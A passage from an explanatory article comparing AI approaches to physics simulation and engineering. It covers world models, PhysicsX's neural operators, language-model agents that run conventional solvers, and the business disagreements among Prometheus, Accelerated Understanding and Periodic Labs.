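| World models | Predictions or 3D scenes of the surroundings | Mostly images and video |
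| Periodic Labs | New materials | Experiments by robots |
| Language-model agents | Instructions for existing solvers | The solvers themselves |

### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, oversees Advanced Machine Intelligence, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, oversees World Labs. Both startups build world models, which Dastin describes as models that understand spatial reality better than AI trained on text, but they are taking different approaches.

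LeCun argues that an intelligent system should predict the consequences of events without predicting every detail. If a glass is about to fall off a table, the system should predict that it will break but need not predict the path of each splinter. In his design, one network compresses what a camera records into an abstract description, and another predicts the description of what comes next. Li's company emphasizes spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and create three-dimensional spaces. Its Marble product turns text, images or video into a scene that users can explore.

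The abstraction that helps LeCun's model could be a serious weakness in a chip simulation, where small details matter. Training on ordinary video wouldn't help much either, because a chip looks the same from outside whether its hottest transistor is at 60 degrees or 110. Dastin reports that Accelerated Understanding is betting on neural operators partly because they can predict phenomena the eye can't see.

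Robotics is a better fit for world models. A robot reaching for a glass has a camera image and a few milliseconds to work with, and it usually needs only a rough prediction of what will happen next, not the stress at a billion points in the glass. A solver would also need the glass's thickness, which the robot might not have.

The two approaches overlap. In a broad sense, any network that predicts the next state of a physical system is a world model, including a neural operator that predicts the weather. But Bezos told CNBC that reports of Prometheus building robots or world models were incorrect.

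### PhysicsX

PhysicsX, a London company, is probably the closest competitor in technology, because it also uses neural operators. *PhysicsX reels in $300M to speed up hardware design with AI* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company raised $300 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.4 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, led the round, and Nvidia, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials also took part.

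PhysicsX's chief executive, Jacomo Corbo, argues that almost every hard problem in the physical economy depends on how quickly and how well engineers and machine operators can work through the physics. The company offers a platform for the engineering teams that already do this work. It combines AI models with tools for organizing simulation data and dozens of templates for adapting the software to a customer's project. PhysicsX says the software performs tasks in seconds that usually take hours or days.

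For its car models, PhysicsX starts with 260 designs that its staff selected and automatically generates variations on them. These cover one kind of product densely, so a new car that resembles one of the 260 is a much easier test than an unfamiliar device. A carmaker may have little need for a model that can also predict the weather. Other PhysicsX models handle combined effects, such as how the current through a chip affects its heat.

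PhysicsX also has a commercial head start. It has customers in more than half a dozen industries, and it says its booked revenue tripled in a year. Accelerated Understanding would have to show that its broader model is more accurate, needs less adaptation or can handle problems too large for PhysicsX's software. But customers can use more than one supplier. Applied Materials, for example, invested in PhysicsX and is also adopting Nvidia's Apollo models.

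### Language models that run existing solvers

A company can also leave the physics to conventional solvers and use a language model to operate them. Dastin notes that various companies already use AI that writes programs and reasons through text for semiconductor applications. To improve a cooling system, for example, such an agent could work like this:

1. Read the engineer's request and write the solver's input files, including the shape, materials and boundary conditions.
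2. Run the solver and fix any errors in the setup.
3. Repeat the run on a finer grid to check whether the answer has settled.
4. Change the design and run it again.

Anandkumar told Business Standard that language-based AI lacks physical grounding and can't "simulate innately" what an experiment will show. Bezos makes a similar point, saying that reading a thousand books on gymnastics wouldn't make someone a good gymnast. Neither argument rules out this approach, because the agent has to write and run software rather than simulate anything innately, and Bezos acknowledges that language models are very good at coding and mathematics.

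Whether such an agent saves more time than a surrogate depends on how long the simulation takes to set up compared with how long it takes to run. According to 宇航猿, setup alone can take days or weeks. If setup takes a week (168 hours) and the solver runs for 12 hours, an agent that does the setup in one hour reduces the total from 180 hours to 13. A surrogate that answers instantly but needs the same week of setup reduces it only to 168.

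The solver takes 12,000 hours to run 1,000 variations on one design, and automatic setup saves only 167 of them. The surrogate still takes just the original week, plus its training time. The engineer could run many copies of the solver at once, but would have to pay for the extra processors.

An agent could also combine the two methods, using a surrogate to search the 1,000 variations and then running a solver on the best few. If agents become the usual way to run simulations, Accelerated Understanding might sell its model as one of the tools they use. The model would then compete with solvers on accuracy and computing cost, and the agent's language model would do the rest of the engineering.

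### Where the companies disagree

Bezos and Anandkumar disagree about how much an engineer can do with physics alone. Anandkumar told Dastin that putting physics at the center is "a nature-centric view" of intelligence, unlike the human-centered view behind language models. Bezos said at the November summit that six great physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, probably wouldn't know where to start if they had to build a toaster oven.

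Metal casting was another of Bezos's examples. Experienced workers still examine X-rays of cast parts for cracks, then add insulation to particular places on the mold and try again. A neural operator could in principle predict how the metal cools and where it is likely to crack, but it would need the alloy's properties and the mold's temperature. Many traditional factories lack even basic digital monitoring, so they may benefit more from better measurements than from a better model.

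In practice, Prometheus also relies heavily on physics. Bajaj told Hoffman that the company creates most of its data itself, and its simulations reduce its need for manufacturers' secrets. It gets the rest from sources that include companies improving their own processes. Factory test results can also reveal equation errors that Accelerated Understanding's checks would miss.

The companies also disagree about how broad their AI should be. Anandkumar wants one AI to answer any physics query from a business, while PhysicsX adapts its software to particular projects. Prometheus is also aiming for breadth, in some ways even more than Anandkumar, because manufacturing includes hundreds of kinds of welding as well as casting, forging, milling and lithography. One of its early researchers told the press anonymously that there is no such thing as a single general engineer. Bajaj has pointed out that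 even language models are becoming specialized, and attributed Anthropic's lead in coding to its focus.

Anandkumar wants simulation to replace most experiments, whereas Periodic Labs wants to automate them. According to eWeek's *Jeff Bezos Unveils AI Startup Project Prometheus*, robots run scientific tests at scale and feed the results back into the models. This is slower than simulation when the equations are known and a computer can solve them, but it may work better for new materials, whose behavior is often too hard to compute exactly. Bezos has invested in both Periodic Labs and Prometheus.
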